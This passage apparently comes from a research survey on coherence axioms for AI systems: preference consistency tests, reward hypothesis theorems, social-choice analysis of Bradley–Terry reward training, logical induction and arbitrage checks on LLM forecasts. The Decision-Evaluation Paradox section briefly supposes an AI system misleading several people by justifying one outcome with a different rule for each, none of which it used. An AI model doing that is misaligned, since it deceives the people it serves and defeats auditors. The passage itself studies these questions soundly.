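Telling the model to try hard worked in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while putting a preferred outcome at stake worked in none. Incident reports grew by 66 words on average when the model was told to try hard, but by fewer than 2 when a preferred outcome was at stake.

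The instruction to try hard beat the same children's hospital prompt that preferred outcomes could not beat, so the null result didn't arise because the models were already doing their best. Larger differences in utility didn't reliably raise the win rate, so the outcomes being too similar in value doesn't explain the result either. The result was the same when the models could reason before writing their essays.

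The possibility that the models didn't believe in the sponsor is harder to rule out. They didn't ignore the promise altogether, because harmful outcomes made their work worse. But developers train models not to assist with harm, and this training could lower the quality of an entry whether or not the model believed anything depended on it. A small effect could also have gone undetected. The judges declared a tie in more than half of the pairs, and the interval extends to 53.6%.

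The experiment is strong evidence against inferring that a model with a coherent ranking has a motive that shapes whatever else it does. But the ranking could still do harm without such a motive. If a charity asks a model how to divide aid among countries, the ranking directly determines the answer. Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Zhou and Ackerman left out the most capable models because of cost. They also didn't test agents that act over many steps, which are the main concern of the argument about dangerous maximisers.

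### Testing and training for consistency

Most of these studies devise their own measures of consistency. The theorems Andrews recommends, which apply to finite sets of choices, would supply standard ones. They would also avoid the problem that some of the classical axioms can't be tested with any finite set of answers. Continuity, for example, requires only that a suitable mixture exist, so failing to find one among the mixtures tested doesn't refute it.

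One of these theorems, which Sydney Afriat published in 1967, concerns a shopper with a budget. If the shopper buys one basket when another was affordable, the purchase reveals that the first is at least as good. If the other was strictly cheaper, the first must be better, because the shopper could have bought the other basket and had money left for more. Suppose a model does the shopping on two days and spends $10 each time:

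| | Apple price | Bread price | Model buys | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | $8 |
| Day 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | $8 |

The choice on day 1 reveals a preference for the first basket, and the choice on day 2 reveals the opposite. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including those that run through a chain of several purchases. Afriat's theorem states that a set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function explains all of them. This function can always be chosen so that it rises with the amount of each good and has diminishing returns.

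The proof constructs the function. Let *x*ₜ be the basket bought at prices *p*ₜ. If the purchases satisfy GARP, it is possible to find a number *u*ₜ and a positive number λₜ for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases *s* and *t*,

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ)

We can now define the utility of any basket *x* as the smallest value of *u*ₜ + λₜ *p*ₜ · (*x* − *x*ₜ) over all purchases *t*. The inequalities ensure that the basket bought in purchase *t* has utility *u*ₜ. Any basket that cost no more at the time makes the last term zero or negative, so its utility is at most *u*ₜ. Every purchase was therefore the best that the shopper could afford.

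GARP either holds or fails, but training works better with a measure of degree. Afriat later suggested hypothetically shrinking the budgets until the contradictions disappear. In the example, the choices stop revealing a preference between the two baskets once each budget falls below $8, or 80% of the real one. The score is therefore 0.8, and Andrews proposes using the shortfall from 1, here 0.2, as a penalty in training. A program can generate the shopping problems, and a second model could search for ones that expose contradictions. Answers that change when the same problem is reworded would count as violations.

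A model can get a perfect score by following a trivial rule. If it always spends half its budget on each good, for example, it never violates GARP, whatever the prices. In a 2023 study that Andrews cites, Yiting Chen and colleagues found average scores above 0.997 for GPT-3.5, higher than people get in similar experiments. Their problems involved only two goods and fairly few budgets, and Andrews expects richer problems to be more demanding.

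Andrews also suggests giving the model one fixed role for each batch of questions and requiring consistency only within that role. This is reasonable, since a forecaster and a shopper needn't have the same preferences. But a model could then pass every batch while following a different utility function in each role. Trhlik and colleagues observed something close to this across writing tasks.

Consistent preferences can still be harmful, so training only against inconsistency could turn an erratic bias into a consistent one. Such training would not penalize GPT-4o for trading ten American lives for one Japanese life if it did so at the same rate in every context.

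Developers therefore need a separate way to influence what a model prefers. Fine-tuning can do this, at least for answers to questionnaires. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly on new questions from 73% to 91%. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to show chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched the targets closely. Neither experiment tested whether the new preferences affect how hard the model works on other tasks.

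## Axioms for reward functions and for combining people's preferences

Developers mostly shape a model's preferences through rewards. This works only if they can express the goal as numbers that add up over time. If the goal comes from many people, developers must also merge those people's judgements into one set of numbers. Researchers have used axioms to study both steps.

### Writing a goal as a reward

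In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a reward after each step and learns to maximise the expected total. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that this framework can describe every goal or purpose, an idea called the reward hypothesis.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out what the reward hypothesis requires. It treats a goal as a preference between lotteries over histories. A history is a list of steps, each an observation followed by an action. If the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every history has a utility. A designer could then reward each step with the change in utility it causes, but that reward might depend on everything that happened before.

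For a reward that depends only on the current step, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It concerns what happens when the same step *t* comes before either of two histories, *A* and *B*. For some number γ between 0 and 1, which may vary with *t*, the agent must be indifferent between these two lotteries:

- *t* followed by *A* with probability 1/(1 + γ), and *B* otherwise
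- *t* followed by *B* with probability 1/(1 + γ), and *A* otherwise

Putting *t* first therefore multiplies the difference in utility between *A* and *B* by γ. Suppose a concert is worth 10 and an evening of television is worth 4. Doing chores first subtracts 1 and halves the value of whatever follows, so γ is ½. Chores and then the concert are worth −1 + 5 = 4, while chores and then television are worth −1 + 2 = 1, so the difference shrinks from 6 to 3. The first lottery gives a ⅔ chance of chores and the concert and a ⅓ chance of television alone. The second gives a ⅔ chance of chores and television and a ⅓ chance of the concert alone. Both are worth 4 on average.

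The theorem says that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward *r* and a discount γ for each step such that

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

and the agent ranks lotteries by expected *u*. To see why the axioms imply this formula, let *B* be the empty history, with a utility of 0. The fifth axiom then says that the utility of *t* followed by *A* is the utility of *t* alone plus γ(*t*) times the utility of *A*.

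The fifth axiom excludes some ordinary goals. Suppose a security robot should check the left gate and the right gate once each, in either order. Whichever gate it checks first, checking the other one next must earn more than checking the same one again. A reward that depends only on the current step can't do this, because it gives a gate the same reward whichever gate came before. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already proved that such tasks exist and provided efficient algorithms to detect them. The robot's designer can fix this by including the previously checked gate in each observation, so that "right after left" and "right after right" can earn different rewards.

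Extra memory doesn't help with goals that violate independence. Suppose a delivery company wants to make as many deliveries as possible while keeping the risk of an accident at or below 1%. A slow plan makes 10 deliveries with a 1% risk, and a fast plan makes 20 with a 2% risk, so the company prefers the slow plan. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the van goes out. This halves both risks, so both plans meet the limit and the company prefers the fast one. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained goals can fall outside the reward hypothesis.

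A reward model for a chatbot usually scores a whole answer at once, so the axiom about time is less of a problem there. But the theorem also assumes a single set of complete and transitive preferences, which a group of people may not have.

### What Bradley–Terry training does with disagreement

To train a language model from human feedback, developers show raters two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score *r*. The usual method assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer *y* to answer *z* is

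P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training sets the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. This makes sense if raters agree about what is good and sometimes make mistakes. If they disagree about what is good, the same calculation works as a voting rule, whether or not the developers intended it to.

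*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) identifies this rule as the Borda count, which ranks answers by their average win rate, meaning how often voters prefer an answer to each of the others, on average. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, because otherwise changing its score would improve the fit. The predicted rate rises with the score, so answers with higher win rates have higher scores. The proof assumes that comparisons are unlimited and that each answer's score can vary freely.

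Suppose somebody asks a chatbot whether to quit their job. The candidates are a blunt answer, a hedged answer and a refusal, and there are three groups of raters:

| Share of raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Blunt | Hedged | Refusal |
| 20% | Blunt | Refusal | Hedged |
| 45% | Hedged | Refusal | Blunt |

The blunt answer beats each of the others by 55% to 45%, and the hedged answer beats the refusal by 80% to 20%. The average win rates are 55% for the blunt answer, 62.5% for the hedged one and 32.5% for the refusal. If every pair is equally common in the data, the fitted scores are 0 for the hedged answer, −0.21 for the blunt one and −0.84 for the refusal. The reward model thus predicts that 45% of raters prefer the blunt answer to the hedged one, but 55% do.

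Pareto optimality, an axiom from voting theory, requires that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher reward. Another axiom, pairwise majority consistency, requires that if the majority's choices between pairs of answers form a ranking, the rewards produce the same ranking. Here the majority ranks the blunt answer first, the hedged answer second and the refusal last. Bradley–Terry training doesn't produce that ranking, so it violates pairwise majority consistency. It satisfies Pareto optimality as long as scores can vary freely.

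One can defend the hedged answer as a compromise, since only 20% of raters put it last, while 45% put the blunt answer last. Critics of the Borda count reply that it favours bland options. Other consequences are harder to defend:

- If nobody had included the refusal, the blunt answer would have scored highest.
- With five nearly identical versions of the blunt answer in the data, those versions would score highest. How many versions there are may depend only on how developers sampled the answers.
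- The first group could get its favourite to the top by pretending to prefer the refusal to the hedged answer.

Halpern and colleagues describe a partial remedy for the second problem, which is to give less weight to answers with many near-copies. But someone then has to decide which answers count as similar.

Neither the Borda count nor majority rule accounts for how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students, but this information matters a great deal to the few who need it. Training on comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave this information out. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, because the comparisons don't record how strong each preference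 is.

### Rewards that are weighted sums of features

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study reward models that compute a weighted sum of fixed features, as when a developer keeps a language model's internal representation of each answer fixed and trains only a final layer on top. They prove that, for these models, Bradley–Terry training and a broad class of similar methods can violate both axioms. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the proof but note that the theorem holds once the value is corrected.

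In one version of the counterexample, three answers have length and politeness values of (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Two thirds of the raters value both features equally, so they rank the answers in that order. The rest care only about brevity and rank them in reverse. The best-fitting weights are 0.47 for length and 0 for politeness.

We can then add a very slightly shorter copy of each answer. The copy of the third answer is also more polite, by twice as much as it is shorter. Everyone prefers this copy to the original, the majority because it is more polite and the minority because it is shorter. But the copies hardly change the fitted weights, so the reward model scores this copy below the original, because being shorter lowers its score and being more polite adds almost nothing. Training could raise the copy's score directly if scores were free, but with a weighted sum it would have to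 change the weights, which would worsen the fit on the many comparisons that the raters dispute.

Ge and colleagues first try to repair the method by using only the majority preference for each pair. This achieves majority consistency, but they prove that no rule based only on majority preferences can guarantee Pareto optimality when rewards are weighted sums. They therefore propose a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It counts how many other answers each answer beats by majority vote, then fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the answer with the most victories among the remaining answers that some weighted sum can rank there without contradicting a unanimous preference.

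This rule satisfies Pareto optimality, and it produces the majority's ranking whenever a weighted sum can produce it. It also puts an answer first if most raters do, and a winning answer still wins if a rater moves it up. These guarantees assume that a weighted sum could reproduce each rater's ranking.

Making reward models more flexible doesn't guarantee Pareto optimality. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that it can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for some simple neural networks of any fixed width. But they construct the counterexample after fixing the model's size, so the result doesn't show that a large network will fail on a given data set.

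With many raters, unanimity is also rare. Hollender and Kraiczy think the axiom matters more if the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty. An answer that is better by every principle should get a higher reward. They show that weighted sums can achieve this if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and some other assumptions hold. Majority consistency can still fail. Developers might therefore make progress by choosing better pairs of answers to compare, without changing the training method.

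### Tests on real feedback

Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. Nasipuri and colleagues tested a related approach on data from an experiment where groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. They looked for a weighted sum that violates as few unanimous and majority preferences as possible. The last column of the table covers majority preferences that were not unanimous.

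| Method | All preferences reversed | Unanimous | Majority only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 17.5% | 2.2% | 22.7% |
| Nasipuri and colleagues | 1.4% | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The improvement is large, but violations were counted on the same rankings used for fitting, so it may be smaller on new statements. The rewards also weren't used to train a language model, so it is unknown whether users would notice any difference.

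Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a different remedy on a data set in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model trained on all the data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25% of the time. Their alternative estimates a range of scores for each answer, which is wide where the judgements conflict, and then ranks answers by the low end of the range. The best version reduced the figure to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. This shows that the way developers merge conflicting judgements can affect safety, although the method wasn't designed to satisfy the voting axioms.

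Majority consistency gives no guidance when majority preferences form a cycle. If three equal groups rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. Although each rater's preferences are transitive, the group's are not, so no set of scores can match all three majorities. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that richer features can make this worse, because a reward model that distinguishes more answers also faces more such cycles. In tests that included joke ratings, sushi rankings and chatbot comparisons, an intermediate number of features often gave the best fit.

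Nash learning from human feedback does not use scores. It trains a model to give answers that raters would prefer at least half the time, on average, to those of any rival model. In the circular case, the ideal solution gives each answer a third of the time. In the job example, it always gives the blunt answer. But *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out that if slightly more than half of raters prefer one of two answers, both Nash learning and the standard method produce a model that always gives that answer. People who want the model's answers to reflect how many raters prefer each one would need a different axiom.

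### The Decision-Evaluation Paradox

People can use an axiom to make decisions or to judge them afterwards. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) show in *Axiomatic Choice and the Decision-Evaluation Paradox* that these two uses can conflict. They describe a decision by the situation, the rule applied and the outcome, and let an axiom refer to any of these.

Suppose a bank's ethics board demands that the bank follow the rule "always lend" during a boom and the rule "never lend" during a recession. A program that lends in booms and refuses in recessions produces every outcome the board wanted. But it is following a third rule, not either of the two the board named, so every decision it makes violates the board's axiom.

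Abramowitz and Mattei prove that the paradox can't arise when an axiom fixes the outcome in every situation and refers only to the rule, or only to which outcomes are acceptable in which situations. Pareto optimality and majority consistency avoid it, because we can check them by comparing the raters' preferences with the resulting rewards. The paradox arises only with an axiom that makes the choice of rule depend on the situation.

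This matters to people who care what would have happened in other circumstances, even though the bank's customers get the same loans either way. Suppose a committee uses the Borda count only when no option beats all the others by majority vote. A member who insists on the Borda count may be satisfied when the Borda winner is chosen, but the committee would have used another rule if one option had beaten all the others.

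If two rules always give the same outcomes, a model trained only on situations and outcomes can't learn which one people had in mind, however much data it has. An AI system could also mislead people by exploiting the fact that different rules can give the same outcome. Arrow proved that no rule for ranking three or more options can respect unanimity, treat each pair of options separately and avoid copying one voter. Suppose three people each care about a different two of these conditions. Abramowitz and Mattei report that, for any set of votes, some outcome is consistent with three different rules, each of which meets one person's two conditions. The system could therefore choose that outcome and justify it to each person with a rule that meets their conditions, without having used any of the three. An auditor could catch this by asking for the rule in advance and checking later decisions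 against it.

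## Logical induction and tests of coherent probability

An agent that maximises expected utility needs probabilities as well as utilities. In 1937 Bruno de Finetti characterised the probabilities that protect an agent from a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Researchers now use the same idea to check the forecasts of language models. Logical induction extends de Finetti's idea to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

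### Dutch books and de Finetti's theorem

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. The forecaster will buy or sell tickets on either event for 60 cents each, and a ticket pays $1 if its event happens. A bettor sells the forecaster half a ticket on each event and receives 60 cents in total. Exactly one of the half-tickets pays out, so the bettor pays 50 cents and gains 10 cents whatever the weather.

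De Finetti's theorem states that a set of probabilities avoids every Dutch book if and only if it can be extended to a probability measure. A probability measure gives every combination of the events a probability of at least 0, gives certainty a probability of 1, and is additive over mutually exclusive events. It is easy to prove that probabilities that extend to a measure avoid every Dutch book. When they are used as betting prices, every bet has an expected profit of zero under that measure, so no set of bets can make a profit in every case.

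For the other direction, we can treat the prices as a point. The two tickets are worth (1, 0) if it rains and (0, 1) if it doesn't. Coherent prices are weighted averages of these points, so they lie on the line segment between them. The forecaster's point, (0.6, 0.6), lies off the segment. A flat boundary can always separate such a set from a point outside it, and the direction perpendicular to the boundary gives the stakes of a Dutch book. Here that direction lowers both prices equally, which means selling equal amounts of both tickets.

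Andrews, whose general proposal for testing models against such theorems came up earlier, measures incoherence by the largest sure profit per unit of total stake:

L(p) = max over *b* of min over ω of Σ bᵢ · (1ᵢ(ω) − pᵢ), with Σ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here *b*ᵢ is the stake on event *i*, with negative stakes for selling, and 1ᵢ(ω) is 1 if the event happens in state ω and 0 otherwise. *L* is 0.1 for the rain forecasts and 0 for any coherent set of forecasts. Standard software calculates *L* quickly if there are few possible states, but 20 unrelated events allow about a million states. The tester also has to know which states are possible.

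### Why coherence requires certainty about every theorem

It is harder to know which states are possible in mathematics than it is for rain. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact is provable, so no possible state has a different digit, and the only coherent probability is 1. A reasoner who assigns it a probability of 10% will sell a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is 7 for 10 cents, and a buyer who has calculated the digit is certain to profit.

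Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with the objection that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against a reasoner by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. To be safe from every Dutch book, a reasoner must be logically omniscient, which means being certain of everything provable. No computer program can achieve this even for ordinary arithmetic, because it would have to separate all provable statements from all refutable ones, which logicians have proved impossible.

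Still, 10% seems a sensible probability for the digit before anyone has calculated it, and 90% does not. Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties people had wanted in a method for assigning such probabilities. Some of them conflict. For example, no method can be computable, coherent in the limit and certain to approach certainty about every general claim as it sees all the examples. They designed their method to have two of the properties, that it is computable and that nobody can exploit it in practice, and proved that ten others follow from these.

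### The criterion

The logical induction criterion weakens de Finetti's standard by limiting what the bettor can calculate. It has four parts:

1. A deductive process publishes a growing list of proved statements. For instance, the list on day *n* might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most *n* characters.
2. The reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every statement, every day. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 0.75 means that the reasoner currently considers it 75% probable.
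3. A trader is a program that chooses a trading strategy each day and buys or sells at that day's prices. Its computing time may grow like a power of *n*, such as *n*³, but not as fast as 2ⁿ. The size of its orders must also vary continuously with the prices.
4. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. Each day, the test values the trader's shares in every world that the published list doesn't yet contradict by the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not".

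A market satisfies the criterion, and counts as a logical inductor, if no such trader exploits it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, note that the exact limit on computing time isn't crucial. A stricter limit would allow fewer traders and so give a weaker criterion.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and the deductive process proves the statement on day 100. A trader buys one share every day. By day 100 it has spent $50, which is the most it could have lost, and its shares are worth $100. It then gains another 50 cents every day, so it exploits the market.

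Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but settle neither A nor B. If A costs 20 cents and B costs 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5. At least ten of the shares must be worth $1 each, so the trader gains at least $5 without knowing which shares those are.

### An algorithm that satisfies the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues construct their algorithm in three stages.

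The algorithm first lists all the traders by pairing every program with every permitted time limit. If a program doesn't produce a valid strategy in time, its trader does nothing that day. One more trader joins each day, so every trader eventually takes part.

The next stage limits their losses. Some traders would lose money forever, which could hide another trader's winnings in the total. The algorithm therefore makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any order that could lose more than the copy's budget. It multiplies the orders of trader *k* with budget *b* by 2^(−*k*−*b*) and adds everything up into one combined trader. The combined trader's losses can never exceed

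Σₖ Σ_b 2^(−k−b) · b = 2

dollars. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader would exploit it too, because a fixed fraction of unlimited winnings is still unlimited and the other copies lose at most $2.

In the last stage, the algorithm sets prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. The proof that such prices exist uses a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the combined trader would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number it would sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. Because orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost $0, so it can't make a profit.

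For example, if the combined trader buys 1 − 2*p* shares of a statement at price *p*, the rule settles at 0.5, where the trader buys none. If the trader always buys one share, the price rises to 1. The algorithm searches for prices close enough to a fixed point that the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n*. These gains add up to no more than $1, so neither the combined trader nor any trader in it exploits the market.

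The continuity condition deals with statements that refer to their own price, such as "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". If a trader bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at any other price, no price would be stable. If a trader buys at low prices and sells at high ones, and its orders vary continuously with the price, there must be a price in between at which it neither buys nor sells.

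### What follows from the criterion

Most of the proofs assume that the prices lack some desirable property and then describe a trader that would profit from this. For instance, if the price of a statement kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The price of every statement must therefore converge.

The limiting prices are coherent. They are 1 for every theorem, 0 for every refutable statement, and strictly between 0 and 1 for any statement the axioms can't settle. Some earlier methods also achieved coherence in the limit, so logical inductors are new mainly in what they learn in finite time.

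Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes drastically longer to run on larger inputs. Running it on input *n* proves that the output is 0, 1 or 2, but this may take until long after day *n*. Yet the inductor's price on day *n* for the statement about input *n* approaches 1 as *n* grows. If the price stayed lower, a trader could keep buying these shares, wait for the proofs and collect the difference. The same holds for any sequence of theorems that a program can write down quickly, however long their proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

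Nobody knows a shortcut for predicting the digits of π. For a sequence of digits too far out for the inductor to calculate in time, its price for "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents, provided that no efficient method can pick out a group of these digits in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. If the price stayed at 8 cents, a trader could buy every share and gain an average of 2 cents per share. Once the deductive process has worked out a digit, the price of the statement about it moves to $0 or $1.

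Logical inductors are also calibrated in the sense that, among statements assigned a probability of about 80%, the proportion that are true approaches 80% if it converges. It may not converge if the statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and a single unpredictable digit determines the truth of each whole block. A probability of 50% is then reasonable for each statement, but every new block is large enough to change the overall proportion substantially.

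Self-trust means, roughly, that the inductor gives a statement a probability of at least 95% on the assumption that it will later give that statement more than 95%. The exact theorem has an exception for paradoxes. If a statement is true exactly when its own probability on day *n* is below 80%, that probability approaches 80% and stays so close that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on.

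### Missing guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical and compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s. No computer can run Solomonoff's method, but practical methods that combine many predictors follow the same principle. They wrote that experiments were still needed to show whether a simplified market with fast traders would learn logical patterns well.

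The guarantees also don't include a deadline for prices to converge. Suppose a computable formula gave, for every theorem and every level below 100%, a day after which the theorem's price would stay above that level. Then we could decide whether any given statement is provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a day when the price is below some level after the formula's deadline for that level. If the statement is provable, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price converges to something below 100%, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide provability for every statement, so no such formula exists.

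A logical inductor's early prices can be arbitrarily bad. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a market's prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether it satisfies the logical induction criterion. A logical inductor could therefore price "1 + 1 = 2" at one cent for the first billion days.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, identifies two further gaps. The theory gives no upper bounds on what a reasoner with limited computing power can do, and no useful estimates of how much computation a given task will take. It therefore can't help a regulator predict what a system of a certain size will be able to work out.

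Logical induction also lacks a theory of action. A user can't direct the algorithm to work on Goldbach's conjecture, because it has no way to select which questions to work on. Its probabilities may also be unsuitable for making decisions. An agent that runs a fixed program may need to consider what would happen if the program chose an action that it provably won't choose. The probability of that choice goes to 0, and the logical induction criterion doesn't guarantee that probabilities conditional on it are reasonable.

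### Choosing without logical omniscience

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply a similar idea directly to choices. Their agent faces a series of decisions and sees the reward only for the option it takes. Before each choice, it also estimates its reward. The theory compares the agent with every efficiently computable hypothesis, meaning a rule that recommends an option and promises a reward each time. The agent must meet two conditions:

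- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested the hypothesis by following its recommendations. In those tests, the total shortfall between promised and actual rewards must grow without limit.

Suppose each decision is between a sure payment *x*, which varies, and an option that pays 0 or 1 according to a remote binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises *x*. The payment always matches the promise, so the agent can't go on rejecting this hypothesis, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least *x*. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, this hypothesis delivers about 0.5 on average in tests, so the agent's estimates must also be at least 0.49.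 The same argument works for every promise below 0.5.

The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least the larger of *x* and 0.5, and the first condition requires its average reward to keep up with them. It can do this only by almost always taking the digit when *x* is below 0.5 and the sure payment when *x* is above 0.5. This policy is sensible, but it can't be derived from ordinary decision theory, under which the agent should simply calculate the digit.

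The theory also handles a decision that a logically omniscient agent cannot make consistently. The first option pays 0.5. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew which option it would choose would always prefer the one it was not going to choose. Under the two conditions, the agent learns to choose the first option and to expect a payoff of 0.5.

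Oesterheld and colleagues prove that computable agents can meet the conditions and that such agents avoid Dutch books, though the guarantees again hold only in the limit. The researchers say that we could not use any theory in practice to work out what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture. The result supplies part of the missing theory of action, but the agents consider only the reward from the current decision, not its effects on later ones.

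When such agents play games against each other, they can settle on a wide range of outcomes, including mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma. We therefore could not predict much about how two AI systems will treat each other just from knowing that they meet the conditions.

### Arbitrage against language models' forecasts

Tests of language models are much more modest. They use a few related questions at a time, where the tester knows how the answers should be related. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten such checks to evaluate forecasts about events years away, before the outcomes are known. One check requires the probabilities of an event and its negation to add up to 1. Another requires the probability of A, times the probability of B given A, to equal the probability of both A and B.

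They measure a violation by the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by changing the forecaster's prices in an imagined market. Moving a price from *p* to *q* earns the trader ln(*q*/*p*) if the event happens and ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) if it doesn't. In the rain example, a trader moves both prices from 0.6 to 0.5. Whatever the weather, one event happens and the other doesn't, so the trader earns ln(0.5/0.6) + ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.04.

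The arbitrage measure gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1 than de Finetti's sure loss does. Suppose one forecaster assigns 0.5 and 0.6 to an event and its negation, and another assigns 0.89 and 0.01. Both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.1, so the sure loss is 0.05 per unit staked for both. The arbitrage measure is about 0.01 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. This seems right for many purposes, because the difference between 1% and 11% often matters more than the difference between 50% and 60%.

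Paleka and colleagues tested eight models from 2024, with and without written reasoning, on questions from forecasting websites and questions generated from news articles. The answers were already known, so the researchers could compare consistency with accuracy. More consistent forecasters were generally more accurate. For some checks, such as the one on conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9, while other checks gave little information.

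Some checks reveal little because a forecaster can pass them without knowing anything. One that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks, including negation. But it fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 isn't 0.5. A check that such a simple strategy can't pass is more likely to distinguish good forecasters from bad ones.

Stronger models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate, so the correlation doesn't show that consistency makes forecasts accurate. To test whether it does, the researchers built a program that generates questions related to the original one, looks for arbitrage among the model's answers and adjusts the forecast to remove it. The adjusted forecasts did better only on the checks used for the adjustment, and they were no more accurate. Consistency therefore looks more like a sign of good forecasting than a cause of it, at least for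 these models and this way of enforcing it.

This limits how useful the checks are for questions about the distant future. They can expose a forecaster that contradicts itself, which is useful when there is no other evidence. But once developers optimise a model for the checks, a good score may no longer indicate accuracy. The correlations also come from questions that resolved within months, so they may not hold for forecasts for 2028, to which the researchers hope to extend them.

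### Consistency as a by-product of training

Training a model for accuracy seems to improve consistency more broadly. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) compares a small model, Qwen3-8B, with OpenForecaster-8B, a version trained with reinforcement learning to forecast events. Andrews points out that the training didn't target consistency. The table gives average violations on four of the ten checks, where lower is better. The frequentist measure is how far the answers are from those of a forecaster that simulates many possible futures and counts how often each event happens.

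| Requirement | Arbitrage, before | Arbitrage, after | Frequentist, before | Frequentist, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.157 | 0.131 |
| If A implies B, A is no more probable than B | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.048 | 0.029 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.033 | 0.025 | 0.205 | 0.187 |
| P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.063 | 0.037 |

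Across all the checks, violations fell by 15% on the arbitrage measure and 4% on the frequentist one. The overall improvement was smaller than on any of these four checks because the model did worse on some others, particularly negation. This is a single small model, but the result fits the idea that consistency partly follows from accuracy. It also shows that a model can become less coherent about an event and its opposite even as its forecasts improve.

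### Success and failure

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, studied negation in more detail. They gave 16 models 60 short scenarios, such as somebody taking an exam, and asked separately for the probability of success and the probability of failure, in per cent. The score for a scenario is

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

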